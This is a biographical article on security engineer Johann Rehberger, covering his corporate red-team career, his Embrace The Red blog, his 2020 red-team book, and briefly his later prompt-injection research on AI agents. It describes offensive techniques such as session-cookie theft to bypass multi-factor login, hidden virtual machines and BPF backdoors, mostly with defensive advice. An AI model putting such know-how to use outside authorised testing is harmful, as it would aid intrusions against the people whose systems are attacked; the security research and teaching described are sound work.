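# Johann Rehberger's career in red teaming and the origins of the Embrace The Red blog

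## Rehberger's career in corporate red teams

Johann Rehberger is a computer security engineer who built red teams at Microsoft and Uber and later became Red Team Director at the video game company Electronic Arts (EA). A red team breaks into its own employer's systems, with permission, so that the employer can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. Rehberger has written about this work on his blog, Embrace The Red, since December 2018, and in a 2020 book on how to set up a red team.

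Readers today are more likely to come across Rehberger's name in connection with AI. Since 2023 he has published attacks on language model applications, which are products such as chatbots and coding agents that feed text to a large language model and display or act on its output. He specialises in prompt injection, in which text supplied to such an application makes it act against the wishes of its user or developer. The software developer Simon Willison, who follows the subject closely on his blog, called him "one of the most credible prompt injection researchers active today" in August 2026. Two months earlier, Rehberger had given a keynote on attacking AI agents at a three-day conference whose programme Stanford Security Lab (2026) published. He came to AI late, after spending most of two decades testing ordinary corporate systems.

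### What a red team does

A red team is a group authorised to attack its own organisation as a real adversary would, to test how well the organisation prevents, detects and responds to attacks. The blue team defends the organisation by monitoring its systems and responding to attacks. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined system and report the weaknesses found, usually with a narrower scope than a red-team operation.

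Suppose a company is about to launch a payment service. Penetration testers would look for as many vulnerabilities in that service as they could find before the launch, perhaps with access to its source code. A red team would start with a goal, such as obtaining the customer records, and pursue it without warning the blue team. It could take any route to the records, including a careless employee, a forgotten server, or the payment service if that were the weakest point.

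The two services use many of the same techniques. SpecterOps, a security firm that sells both, says in *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026) that they differ in what the client wants tested. A client hiring a red team wants to know which assets matter most and whether an attacker could reach them unnoticed. A list of flaws in one application isn't enough to determine this, because a real intruder may get through by combining several small oversights, none of which looks serious by itself. TrustedSec's *Inside the Modern Red Team* includes this chaining in its definition of red teaming.

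Much of the interesting work therefore comes after the break-in. This stage, called post-exploitation, includes activities such as collecting credentials and moving to other systems. Some in-house teams skip the break-in and start here. *What is an Offensive Security Team?* (2019), from the login software company Okta, describes its "assumed compromise" approach. The team assumes that a hacker already has some access, then asks what that person could reach, how the company would detect it, and what to fix together with the blue team.

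In a 2020 Embrace The Red post, *What does an offensive security team actually do?*, Rehberger declined to give an official definition of red teaming, saying that a red team "defines itself whatever it wants to be or do". He mostly preferred the terms "attack team" and "offensive security". He thought it more useful to describe a team by the services it provides to its customers, who are the rest of the company, including the blue team.

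One of those services is the security assessment, which an engineering team requests for a new product or feature. He noted that some people class this as the classical penetration test. In a red-team operation, by contrast, leadership authorises the work, the team sets objectives and gets them approved, and the people targeted typically don't know it is happening. A mature team may imitate a particular criminal or state-backed group, or physically break into a building.

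The post also covers "purple" operations, in which red and blue teams work side by side. The attackers run an attack and everyone checks whether it set off an alarm. If it didn't, the defenders fix the detection and the attackers repeat the attack, until there is measurable improvement. Rehberger rated this among the most effective ways to strengthen a company's defences quickly. But he thought someone still had to attack without limits or warning to test whether the joint practice had worked, and that the case for hiring outsiders gets stronger if the internal team never does this.

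He acknowledged that internal red teams always have a handicap, because employees may not break the law as real adversaries do. Some scenarios can only be run as tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an attack. He saw it as a side benefit that executives and board members can take part in these exercises.

Rehberger wanted an attack team to do more than break into systems. He wanted it involved while engineers were still designing a system, and called this one of the biggest assets of having such a team in-house, though he conceded that some attack teams consider this work outside their mission. He also wanted the team to help during real incidents by guessing the intruder's next move. He counted that as part of the "homefield advantage", his term for what an internal security team has over an outside attacker, such as knowledge of its own systems and access to colleagues.

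### Microsoft: from code review to Azure Data

Rehberger gives the fullest account of how he came to red teaming in *Hijacking AI Memory* (2025), a Strike Graph podcast interview with Justin Beals. He started as a consultant at Microsoft Austria, developing web applications and databases, then moved to the company's headquarters in Redmond to join its database division. Microsoft was pushing hard on security around that time, and he happened to be reviewing code.

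Rehberger told Beals that he is an okay developer but a slow one, because he keeps stopping to think about corner cases and what could go wrong. The same habit let him spot problems quickly when he reviewed other people's code. Microsoft's security team noticed and asked him to join. By his account, he went from developer to tester to lead of a penetration testing group, and came to lead a red team as Microsoft moved into the cloud.

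Rehberger founded that team and led it as Principal Security Engineering Manager. It belonged to Azure Data, the part of Microsoft's cloud business that runs data services for other companies. He named some of the products on the platform: Azure SQL Database, a hosted database; Azure Data Lake, a store for very large amounts of raw data; and Azure Machine Learning, a service for building and running models. His work at Microsoft therefore already covered a machine learning product, although by his own account he had not yet studied how such models work internally.

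His biographies disagree about what kind of team he established in Azure Data. In 2020 Packt, the publisher of his book, called it "a penetration test team". The Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, called it "a Red Team" in its speaker profile of December 2025. Beals, introducing him, called it an offensive security team. Under the definitions above, penetration test teams and red teams do different jobs. The interview suggests that he led penetration testers first and a red team afterwards, quite possibly with some of the same people, so the later wording may not be an attempt to make his role sound more impressive. He also may not have given the choice of word much thought, since he wrote in 2020 that he stays out of arguments over these terms.

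Neither Packt nor CCC says when Rehberger worked at Microsoft. Packt said in 2020 that he had over fifteen years of experience, so he started working in security by about 2005.

When asked what he took from this period, Rehberger talked more about method than about particular break-ins. He told Beals that he grew up with threat modelling, which means drawing how data flows through a system, marking each "trust boundary" where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one, and asking what could go wrong there. The standard example is a form that passes text from strangers to a database. He thought a whiteboard was enough for this. He also considered some form of code review critical, because the code reveals so much about an application's flaws.

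He had also watched companies adopt web applications, then Web 2.0, then the cloud, each of which brought its own security problems. In the cloud, for instance, customers share physical machines, so attackers can target the software that keeps them apart. He saw AI as the next step in that sequence.

Rehberger also stressed the need to secure red teams themselves in *Johann Rehberger on Researching AI & LLM Attacks* (2024), an episode of Microsoft's security podcast, The BlueHat Podcast. A red team accumulates attack tools, captured passwords and detailed notes on its employer's weak points, and an intruder could steal all of it.

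### Uber, independent work and Electronic Arts

Rehberger went from Microsoft to Uber, the ride-hailing company, and built a red team there. There is little evidence about this period, and almost all of it comes from him. Packt and CCC each mention it briefly, and in the Strike Graph interview he added only that he had led the red team "for a while". The Org, an online directory of company staff, lists his title as Security Engineering Manager. None of these sources describes what the team attacked or found.

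Rehberger had left Uber by the time his book came out in 2020. Packt described him then as an independent security and software engineer who had "recently" built the Uber team. He told Beals that he took time off after Uber to help get a startup going, which he didn't name, and that he liked the energy and how fast one learns. The Org lists him as an adviser to DevZero, a company that makes cloud development environments, but doesn't identify it as that startup. It also lists him as owner and "Chief Hacking Officer" of WUNDERWUZZI, LLC since 2014. If that date is right, he had his own company well before he worked independently full time.

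Beals introduced Rehberger in April 2025 as Red Team Director at EA and, a few sentences later, as someone who "currently operates as an independent security and software engineer". The second description closely matches Packt's wording from 2020, so it probably came from an old biography from his independent period rather than describing a second job. In the interview, Rehberger said the startup came first and that he then went "fully back into the security space" at EA.

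The Org's directory entry lists November 2021 as Rehberger's start date at EA. No other source establishes the month, and a directory entry is weaker evidence than a company announcement, but the date fits the order of events he gave.

An undated job advert for a Red Team Director at EA gives some idea of the role, though it may not be the advert that Rehberger answered. The director reported to the vice president in charge of enterprise security, in a company that then had more than 20,000 people at over 38 sites. The duties included attacking EA's internal and external applications, building tools to automate security assessments, helping to investigate real incidents and training junior staff. EA also wanted help building a company-wide application security programme, on top of what it called "classic" red-team activities and penetration testing. This broad role is much closer to the services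 listed in Rehberger's 2020 post than to the narrow idea of a red team that only stages secret break-ins.

Rehberger has given one small hint that his corporate work involved AI attacks. In the interview *How prompt injection attacks work*, which a community manager at the password-manager company 1Password posted in August (1P_nick, 2026), the host asked whether he had seen successful prompt injections in the real world. Rehberger replied that he had seen emulations "while I was part of red teaming organizations", meaning that red teams had imitated such attacks. He did not name a company, but prompt injection only got its name in 2022, and EA is the only red-team employer in his biographies after that date.

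The past tense in that answer leaves it unclear whether Rehberger still works at EA. The latest dated source that names EA as his employer is CCC's December 2025 profile, which describes him as "currently" there. In April 2026, Handelman (2026) posted one of Rehberger's conference talks under the title *[un]prompted 2026* and gave Rehberger's position as Red Team Director, without naming a company. The June programme from Stanford Security Lab lists "Embrace The Red" beside his name.

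None of these sources reports that he left, and each detail has a more ordinary explanation. Researchers often present work done outside their job under the name of their own project. Willison called him an "independent AI researcher" in August 2025, four months before CCC described him as working at EA, so such labels are poor evidence of who employs him. In the interview, he could have used the past tense because he was describing particular exercises, not because he had quit. His employment at EA is documented up to December 2025 and unconfirmed after that.

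### Degrees, teaching and the MITRE catalogues

Rehberger holds a master's degree in computer security from the University of Liverpool. The Org also lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of Derby. He taught ethical hacking, which means breaking into systems with their owners' consent, at the University of Washington in Seattle. Packt described the teaching in the past tense in 2020. The information about the master's degree and the teaching comes from his own biographies, which agree on both.

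The same biographies credit him with contributions to two reference works from MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of techniques used to attack computer systems in general. It groups them by the attacker's goal, such as getting in, stealing credentials or moving from one machine to the next, and its entries give examples of real intruders who used the technique, along with advice on detecting it. A red team can use it to plan a realistic attack, and a blue team can use it to check which techniques it would notice. Rehberger's contribution to ATT&CK concerned the theft of browser cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to a website.

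MITRE ATLAS is the equivalent of the ATT&CK catalogue for attacks on AI systems. Rehberger's 2020 Packt biography mentions only ATT&CK, but his 2025 CCC biography mentions both. In the 1Password interview, he recommended ATLAS to newcomers for its real-world scenarios.

Rehberger's handle, wunderwuzzi, appears at the top of Embrace The Red, above the blog's motto, "learn the hacks, stop the attacks". He also used the name for his company and, with a number added, for his Twitter account. In Austrian German, a *Wunderwuzzi* is someone with a knack for everything, and the word is usually slightly mocking. There is apparently a funny story behind his choice of the name, which the cloud security company Wiz mentioned when promoting its podcast episode with him.

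## The blog's beginnings as a red-team notebook, 2018 to 2022

Rehberger published the first post on Embrace The Red, *Pass the Cookie and Pivot to the Clouds*, on 16 December 2018. It explained how an attacker who already controls someone's computer can enter that person's online accounts without a password, even if the accounts have multi-factor authentication. Until the end of 2022, he continued to write about such techniques for people who attack or defend corporate networks. From September 2020, he also wrote about machine learning.

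### How a stolen cookie defeats multi-factor login

With multi-factor authentication, a user logs in with a password plus something else, such as a code from a phone. Nobody would put up with doing that on every click, so after login the website gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. The website treats anyone who presents this cookie as logged in. Festival wristbands work in much the same way, since staff check tickets and ID at the gate and afterwards look only at wrists.

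"Pass the cookie" is a post-exploitation technique, used after an attacker has broken into the victim's computer. The attacker searches the computer's disk and memory, where browsers keep cookies, and copies those for a valuable site, such as the console a company uses to run its cloud servers. The attacker then loads them into a browser on their own machine. The site accepts the valid cookie and opens the victim's account without requiring the phone code, because the victim entered that before the site issued the cookie. Rehberger called the cookie "in the end still a single factor".

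Many cookies stay valid for a long time, so the victim doesn't have to be using the site when the attacker steals them. A stolen cookie also lets the attacker move from an office computer to the company's cloud services, which is the "pivot" in the title. Rehberger demonstrated this on GitHub, where programmers store code, and on Google's cloud platform.

He then suggested that defenders watch for programs that copy a browser's memory, logins from odd places or at odd times, and unusual activity on critical sites. He also advised them to imitate the attack, with permission, to test whether their alarms worked.

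To limit the damage, he suggested keeping software up to date, deleting cookies regularly and giving nobody else administrator rights on one's machine. These steps offer limited protection, because someone who controls the computer can wait for the next login and take the new cookie. His stronger suggestions were to open sensitive sites only from a dedicated machine, and to have sites ask for further proof of identity before a sensitive operation.

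The post also had a table of the cookies worth stealing at eight services, including Amazon's cloud and Gmail. Rehberger meant it for red teams testing their own companies, though a criminal could have used it too. His later technical posts also gave a working attack in enough detail to reproduce, advice on detecting it and a reminder to get authorisation first.

### From a five-minute talk to MITRE ATT&CK

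Thirteen days after the post, Rehberger presented the technique at 35C3, the CCC's 2018 congress. The schedule in 35C3 Wiki's *Lightning-Talks* (2019) lists his talk as five minutes long, on 29 December.

MITRE was preparing to extend its ATT&CK catalogue to cloud services. Its staff had read Rehberger's post by 5 April 2019, the retrieval date cited in MITRE's *Steal Web Session Cookie* (2019). MITRE released the cloud material, with 36 new or updated techniques, on 24 October. MITRE's *Updates* (2019) says that a lack of public incident reports made the work difficult and that almost all the ideas for techniques came from the community. A public write-up by a working red teamer was therefore unusually useful to MITRE. *Updates* also lists browser cookies among the credentials that attackers wanted for getting into cloud software.

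ATT&CK now has one entry on stealing session cookies and another on using them to log in, and MITRE credits Rehberger as a contributor to both. In a note on his post, Rehberger wrote that the technique had entered ATT&CK in October 2019. MITRE created the entry on stealing cookies on 8 October that year, but it created the entry on using them, *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020), on 30 January 2020.

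The gap exists because MITRE reorganised the catalogue. The security firm Glexia keeps a copy of an older entry on using cookies, *T1506*, which MITRE has since withdrawn and replaced with the current entry. MITRE's *Updates July 2020* (2020) describes how the maintainers divided ATT&CK into broad techniques and narrower sub-techniques, and made a new heading for credentials other than passwords. They put the cookie entry under that heading with a new number and, it seems, a new creation date. Rehberger's October 2019 date is correct for the original entry.

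The best-known intrusion in these entries is the SolarWinds compromise, a Russian espionage campaign discovered in December 2020. The attackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. According to MITRE, they stole cookies by copying targeted users' Chrome data folders. They then used stolen cookies to reach cloud resources, the technique Rehberger had described two years earlier.

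The same attackers got past multi-factor authentication on an email account by using a stolen secret key to forge a valid cookie, as MITRE explains in *Forge Web Credentials* (2020). MITRE also mentions this in its entry on using stolen cookies, but the attackers didn't take the cookie from a victim's browser, so it isn't quite an example of Rehberger's technique.

Nothing suggests that the SolarWinds attackers got the idea from Rehberger. Evilginx 2, a phishing tool that captures session cookies through a fake login page, had come out in July 2018, five months before his post. He contributed a memorable name for the attack and an explanation clear enough for defenders to act on. They still need to act, since by November 2026 MITRE listed 30 groups, campaigns and pieces of software as examples of cookie theft.

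### Output, platform and name

According to the blog's archive, Rehberger published no other posts in 2018 and eleven in 2019. Some were short notes on tools he had written, such as the phishing proxy KoiPhish and a script that tried common passwords against many accounts. In one post, he reported that Google was leaking users' alternate email addresses.

He then began posting much more often. Embrace The Red had 42 posts for 2020 by late October, and he added at least eight more that year. His book came out that spring and he was working independently, so he probably had more time to write and more reason to look for readers. Several of the posts promote the book or develop its ideas on management and measurement. The blog's dated list has 18 posts for 2021 and 15 for 2022.

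Rehberger wrote repeatedly about cookies. He covered cookie theft in an attack on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and his own "pass the cookie" article in the hacker magazine *2600*. In 2020 he also examined how attackers could misuse the debugging features of Chrome, Edge and Firefox. These features let a programmer control a browser from outside, so they can give an intruder access to its cookies.

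Sometime between 3 July and 24 August 2019, Rehberger announced that the blog now used Hugo, a program that turns text files into web pages.

It is unclear when Rehberger chose the name Embrace The Red. The first part of his book, whose release he announced on 2 April 2020, is titled "Embracing The Red". The earliest post title to use the blog's name appeared between 22 June and 14 July that year, when he reported that Feedspot, a site that ranks blogs, had put "Embrace the Red" among its top 15 on penetration testing. The blog must already have had the name for Feedspot to rank it, and could easily have had it since 2018, so these dates don't show whether the book or the blog used it first. All the blog's pages now carry the same heading, so the heading doesn't help to date the name.

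### A leaked Mozilla token and a bunny in the manager's chair

*$3000 Bug Bounty Award from Mozilla for a successful targeted Credential Hunt*, from May 2020, shows how Rehberger looked for weaknesses. He had been studying Mozilla's web browser, Firefox, and noticed from the organisation's bug reports that its engineers reviewed code in a program called Phabricator. He knew from earlier red-team work that engineers often create access tokens for Phabricator, strings of characters that let a program log in on someone's behalf. He also knew what these tokens look like, so he searched for a leaked one.

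He found a working Phabricator token on GitHub, along with another for Mozilla's bug tracker. He used the Phabricator token to look up whose account it belonged to, found that it was a Mozilla account, and reported it without going further. Mozilla fixed the problem almost immediately, investigated whether anyone had misused the token and searched for similar leaks. It paid him $3,000 under its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses.

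Many companies run automated scanners to find leaked credentials. Rehberger argued that scanners can miss a token whose format they don't recognise, while a person who has found out which tools a company uses can search specifically for those tools' tokens. He found a real leak this way with little effort, though one success doesn't show how often the method works.

Rehberger's idea for the Shadowbunny dates from around 2016. He wrote in *Beware of the Shadowbunny* (September 2020) that he returned from a two-week holiday in Austria to find that his team had put a giant toy rabbit in his chair. The rabbit seemed to him a legitimate replacement for the manager, since hardly anyone had noticed his absence. He had been thinking about using virtual machines in red-team operations at the time, and the two ideas merged.

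A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. The security software that companies install on their real computers usually can't monitor what happens inside a virtual machine. An attacker who already has administrator rights on a computer can set up a virtual machine there and work from inside it. They can encrypt its disk to hinder investigators, set it to start again whenever the real computer restarts, and, with some virtual machine products, give it direct access to the real computer's files.

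Rehberger used Shadowbunnies mostly to measure how long a red team could stay in a network. He also used them in exercises that imitated criminals who secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. In those exercises, the virtual machine also limited the damage that the untrusted mining software could do to the company.

Real attackers also used virtual machines. *Virtual Machines Used to Hide Activity?*, by the security firm Secureworks, describes an intruder who tried to use one in a client's network in July 2016, probably to avoid detection. By 2020, the criminals behind the Ragnar Locker ransomware were running it inside a virtual machine and encrypting the victim's files through a shared folder.

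Rehberger cited Ragnar Locker as a reason to go public, which he first did in an article for PenTest Magazine in June 2020. He wrote in *Shadowbunny article published in the PenTest Magazine* that more attention would improve the chances of detecting such attacks. He advised defenders to keep track of the virtual machines on their computers and to look for virtual machines with unusually small disks, silently installed virtualisation software, and settings that suppress notifications to the user.

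The technique entered ATT&CK the same month, and MITRE's *Hide Artifacts* (2020) names Rehberger among ten contributors, so his ATT&CK credits extend beyond cookies. He predicted that malware would use virtual machines more often. In June 2026, NVISO's *The Detection & Response Chronicles* (2026) described a recent investigation in which attackers had done this with QEMU, a free program for running virtual machines. This single case shows that the method remained useful, but not that it became more common.

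### A flaw in VS Code and backdoors in Linux

In August 2020 Rehberger was building his own machine learning project, Husky AI, and had listed ways someone might attack it. One was to tamper with its developer's tools. He was writing the code in Visual Studio Code, a popular Microsoft editor, with an extension for the programming language Python, and he found that the extension was vulnerable to this kind of attack.

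The problem involved notebooks, files that combine code with its results. When code in a notebook failed, the extension displayed an error message without making its text safe, so the editor would run any web code an attacker had put there. Rehberger explained in *CVE 2020-16977* (2020) that this could let the attacker steal the user's information or, at worst, take over the computer. The attacker could plant the code in the notebook file or, if the notebook connected to a server they influenced, send it from there in an error message.

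Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 25 August. The company opened a case the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, after he asked twice about progress. It had a fix by the end of the month and released it in October. Microsoft's *CVE-2020-16977*, the official public record of the flaw, gives it a severity score of 7 out of 10 and notes that a victim would have to open a specially crafted file. That makes an attack harder, but people who work on machine learning often share notebooks.

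A year later Rehberger took up BPF, a subject he didn't yet know well. BPF lets users run small programs inside the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Linux Journal's *BPF For Observability* introduces it as a way to see what a system is doing, and engineers use it to find out why a server is slow. Rehberger wanted to know what an attacker could do with it. He published six posts under the heading "Offensive BPF" between 30 September and 20 October 2021, and another in July 2022.

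Guillaume Fournier, a security engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, had already presented attacks of this kind that August at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, in a talk called *eBPF, I thought we were friends*. Rehberger described his series as a way of learning the subject, and he was open about how slowly it went.

In the second post, *Offensive BPF: Malicious bpftrace*, he built a simple backdoor, a hidden way back into a computer that an attacker has taken over. His program watched incoming network connections and ran a command whenever one arrived from a chosen address and port number. The connection could be to any service, so an ordinary-looking visit to a web server could trigger it. The basics took him close to three days, on and off. One part of the code worked only if he read two values in a certain order, and he admitted he couldn't explain why. He also held back some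 features of the version he meant to use in red-team operations.

The fourth post, *Offensive BPF: What's in the bpfcc-tools box?*, covered ready-made BPF tools. Performance engineers were pushing to have these installed on production servers, which would let an intruder spy on a machine without bringing their own tools.

Rehberger advised blue teams to log BPF use across their machines and inspect the running BPF programs. These programs disappear when a computer restarts, so he told defenders to watch for anything that reloads them. He also warned that a skilled attacker might use BPF to falsify what defenders see, which would make some of this advice ineffective.

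*ROPC - So, you think you have MFA?*, published in October 2022, returned to the problem of his first post. ROPC is a login method in which a program sends a username and password directly to the server, with no step for a second factor. If a company leaves it enabled, an attacker who has guessed a password may not need to steal a cookie.

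## The 2020 book on building a red team

Packt published Rehberger's book, *Cybersecurity Attacks – Red Team Strategies*, in March 2020. In his announcement on Embrace The Red, he wrote that it had taken him 18 months of evenings, weekends and holidays, beginning in a Seattle coffee shop. He must have started in about autumn 2018, shortly before his first blog post. The book grew from a 100-page first draft to 524 pages.

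The first four chapters, "Embracing The Red", explain how to set up and run a red team, which Rehberger had by then done at Microsoft and Uber. These chapters suit beginners, but the other eight are technical and assume some experience of penetration testing and programming. According to its subtitle, the book is a guide to building a "penetration testing program", a term Rehberger often uses interchangeably with "red team".

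### Why a company should attack itself

In *Section 1*, Rehberger argues that because no company can prevent every break-in, it also has to detect intruders and respond to them. It can't know how well it does either until someone tries to get in. He calls the red team a devil's advocate. When everyone is coming to agree that a system is safe, the team shows what an intruder could do to it.

Rehberger wrote that the first big pitfall for red teams is that a successful break-in doesn't by itself make a company safer. He said red teams know this problem well because the password that got them in last year still works this year. He therefore wanted the team to measure weaknesses and report them to the people who decide how much to spend on fixing them. That requires support from executives other than the chief security officer, who probably already supports the team.

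He suggested two ways to win that support. One is to collect data, such as the cost of break-ins at similar companies and the company's own past incidents. The other is to run a small demonstration by searching the company's internal websites and source code for readable passwords, then working out how much damage a malicious employee could do with them. The demonstration seems more likely to persuade, since executives can more easily dismiss a break-in at another company than passwords found in their own.

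A new programme may have only one full-time person, and at that stage Rehberger wouldn't spend much time on where the job fits in the organisation chart. Later, he would prefer an independent group that informs top executives directly. He disliked having penetration testers report to the head of the blue team, because it gives the wrong impression of the testers' purpose and would let that manager decide how to present the blue team's failures.

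In *Chapter 1*, Rehberger gave examples of rules that leadership and the legal department should approve before any attack. The team shouldn't deliberately take systems offline without explicit permission, and it should consult a "no-strike list" of systems it may not touch. It should also work "surgically" rather than "carpet bombing" its targets. Later in the chapter, however, he wrote that large-scale attacks often give a much better understanding of a company's systems because they uncover things nobody knew about. Working surgically is still a sensible default, since a large-scale attack is more likely to break something by accident.

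### Homefield advantage in practice

Rehberger had been using the term "homefield advantage" for several years when he explained it on Embrace The Red in August 2019. A company's own red team can ask which servers the company owns, who runs them and which ones matter, whereas an intruder has to discover this. In the blog's *Cybersecurity* post, he complained that many penetration testers waste this advantage by working alone and throwing a long report "over the fence".

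His main remedy was the purple operation, and he had led some with more than 30 participants. In *Leveraging homefield advantage*, a section of the book's second chapter, he argued for also including engineers and business staff. Engineers know where a product fails to log activity, and business staff know which losses would hurt the company most.

Rehberger also recommended automated tests of the whole alarm system. Antivirus software might catch a well-known password-stealing program, for example, but a wrong setting could stop the alert from reaching anyone who would act on it. A test of the antivirus software alone would miss this problem.

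He told penetration testers to treat getting caught as good news, though embarrassing, because it means the defences work. His boldest suggestion was that they then hand over their own computers for the blue team to examine. He expected most red teamers to object strongly, which he thought might be a reason to do it. He had handed over his own, and a blue team colleague showed him how to recover fragments of old remote-desktop sessions, which reveal what had been on an attacker's screen. The exercise gives the blue team practice at investigating and teaches the red team what traces it leaves.

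Decoys are another use of homefield advantage. A red team can invent colleagues and watch for anyone who emails them, since a real employee would have little reason to. It can also plant a fake archive of its findings and have the blue team monitor it.

Rehberger saw a danger in too much cooperation, because teams that work together for a long time may start to think alike and stop looking for new ways in. He connected this with the "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to small departures from safe practice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. To keep teams from falling into this, he suggested hiring people with different backgrounds, as well as the unannounced attacks and outside testers he also favoured on the blog. He also thought a red team leader should count it as a personal failure if the same technique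 kept working for a long time, because it meant the team hadn't persuaded anyone to fix the problem.

Chris Dale (2020) also made the case for cooperation. In a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, he wrote that rival red and blue teams often miss opportunities that would benefit both.

### Privacy tests and other unusual operations

The fourth chapter covers operations with less usual targets. For privacy testing, Rehberger divided the work into four kinds:

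- looking for customer data in places that too many employees can open
- acting as a malicious insider
- exploiting weaknesses in a system to reach personal data
- trying to work out who the people in supposedly anonymous data are

An ordinary red-team operation could miss the first of these. If thousands of employees are allowed to open a file of customer records, nobody has to break in to read it, but the company may still be violating privacy law. Rehberger also proposed sending internal teams a "virtual bill," apparently to show them what a violation could cost.

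He returned to the subject in July 2020 with a post called "Motivated Intruder". In data protection, a motivated intruder is an imaginary person with no special knowledge who tries to identify people in anonymised data. The test is useful because removing names often isn't enough. A postcode, birth date and job title together may point to only one person.

The contents list published by O'Reilly shows that Rehberger considered a wide range of targets. One operation mines cryptocurrency on company computers to show the financial impact of an intrusion. Another interferes with telemetry, the usage data that products send back to their makers. Developers use this data to decide which features to build, so someone who fakes it can influence the product without changing its code. Red teams could also attack the blue team, each other, or machine learning systems. In "Operation Vigilante", the red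 team fixes problems instead of just reporting them.

### Measuring risk in money

In *Defining metrics and KPIs*, Rehberger distinguished internal metrics, which track what the team has promised to do, such as delivering a certain number of tests on time or hiring two more people, from adversarial metrics, which track what its attacks achieved, such as how many computers it compromised. He suggested showing the daily count of compromised computers on a dashboard where the blue team works, to motivate it to bring the number down. Internal metrics are easier to collect, but a team could meet all its internal targets without making the company any harder to break into.

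Neither kind distinguishes much between minor and serious weaknesses, so a company also needs a way to tell which are serious. Companies usually use a severity score, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. Rehberger considered CVSS a good starting point for describing a flaw in technical terms, and the book's answer key includes it among the details to record for each finding. But he had two objections to using it to decide where to spend money.

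The first was that the score leaves out the business context. The same flaw could be a nuisance on a company's lunch-menu page and a disaster on its payment page. The second was that the scores rank flaws but can't be added together. Two flaws rated 5 don't equal one rated 10, so a manager can't use the scores to work out the total risk to a system.

Rehberger wanted to express risk as a probability of losing money. In his June 2020 Embrace The Red post *Red Teaming and Monte Carlo Simulations*, he imagined someone saying in a meeting that a website flaw had a 40% chance of being exploited within three months, at a cost of between $1,000 and $90,000. He took the method from a book by Hubbard on measuring cybersecurity risk, and said the idea wasn't his own.

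In this method, experts first list the threats to a system and estimate the probability of each one happening within a year. For each threat, they then give a range of losses that they are 90% confident contains the true figure. Hubbard recommends averaging the answers of at least five experts. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation, which Rehberger ran in Excel, simulates the year many times using random numbers and counts how often each total loss occurs.

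As an invented example, suppose an attack has a 20% chance of happening in any year and would cost between $100,000 and $900,000, with every amount in that range equally likely. The computer simulates 10,000 years. The attack happens in about 2,000 of them, and in about half of those it costs more than $500,000. That is about 1,000 years out of 10,000, so the company has a 10% chance of losing more than $500,000 in a year.

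Now add a second attack with a 10% yearly chance and the same range of losses. In some simulated years only one attack happens, in a few both do, and the computer adds up the losses each time. The total exceeds $500,000 in roughly 1,500 of the 10,000 years, so the chance rises to about 15%. Severity scores can't be combined in this way. (A realistic model would usually make small losses more common than large ones, but the counting works the same way.)

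For the set of threats in Rehberger's example, the simulation gave about a 20% chance of losing $500,000 within a year. An executive can compare that risk with the cost of fixing the system.

Rehberger anticipated the obvious objection that nobody knows the probabilities, and replied that simulation helps people deal with this kind of uncertainty. That is only partly true. A simulation shows what follows from the experts' estimates, including how unsure they are about the losses, but it can't correct a bad estimate. Averaging five experts' estimates helps if they make different mistakes, but if all five have overlooked the same weakness, the simulation will produce a precise but wrong result.

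He had a better way to estimate the size of the losses. Companies already put prices on flaws through bug bounties. Facebook had just paid $20,000 for one website flaw, and Mozilla had paid him $3,000. He treated these payments as the low end of what a flaw might cost and used actual break-ins, with their stolen customer data and regulatory fines, for the high end. He admitted that estimating every flaw separately might be too detailed, and described the whole approach as an experiment.

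Some other security people were already frustrated with scores. The summary of *Super Prognostication II*, a 2019 RSA Conference talk, called the usual risk charts "just bad science" and said the talk would teach Monte Carlo simulation instead.

### Why maturity scores can mislead

Companies also want to know how good their red team is. A common tool for assessing this kind of thing is a maturity model, a series of levels from improvised work to a smooth, repeatable process. Carnegie Mellon University developed a well-known one for software engineering, and the TMMi Foundation made a version for software testing. Rehberger adapted the testing version to red teams in the book, calling this "an experimental idea", and again in a July 2020 Embrace The Red post, *Illusion of Control*. He added a sixth level.

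| Level | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Finds weaknesses by chance or hears about them from customers |
| 2. Managed | Concentrates on prevention, with perhaps one penetration test a year |
| 3. Defined | Sets up an internal attack team with written rules, and invests in detecting break-ins |
| 4. Measured | Tracks progress with metrics and shares findings between its attack teams |
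| 5. Optimized | Keeps a catalogue of attacks relevant to it and automates tests |
| 6. Illusion of control | Sets up an entirely new red team |

Rehberger thought the big risk lay at level 5, where everything is supposed to be predictable. The people who run the process also judge whether it works, so they may confirm their own views. Their automated tests can pass every day while an attacker uses a method that isn't in the catalogue. Unlike a factory, which benefits from repeating the same process, a red team faces opponents who look for whatever it has stopped checking.

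He therefore wanted the company to start again with people who have no inside knowledge and don't share the old team's assumptions. This gives up the homefield advantage that he spent much of the second chapter promoting. The two ideas are compatible if the established team uses its knowledge to improve the defences and the newcomers check what it has missed. But few companies could afford a second red team. Hiring an outside firm for a single assessment, which he also recommended, would give some of the same benefit for much less money.

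Rehberger still thought maturity models had some use. In *Understanding the illusion of control*, he quoted the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful, and told readers to keep whatever helped their team. He objected to making a higher level the goal, because a team can reach one without making the company any harder to attack.

### Attack graphs and the technical chapters

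The second half of the book begins with two chapters on graphs. An attack graph is a map of the routes an attacker could take. Each point is something like a person, a computer or an account, and each line is a connection the attacker could use. For instance, an employee may administer a server, the server may hold a password, and the password may open the customer database. On the graph, these facts form a path from one employee to every customer record, though none of them looks alarming in a list.

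Chapter 5 explains how to store such a map in a graph database, which can search for these paths automatically. Chapter 6 builds a larger map that includes the cloud systems of a fictional company, the Shadow Bunny corporation, named after Rehberger's toy rabbit. Homefield advantage matters a great deal here because colleagues can supply lists of computers and administrators. Rehberger also published a post on creating and presenting attack graphs four days after he announced the book's release.

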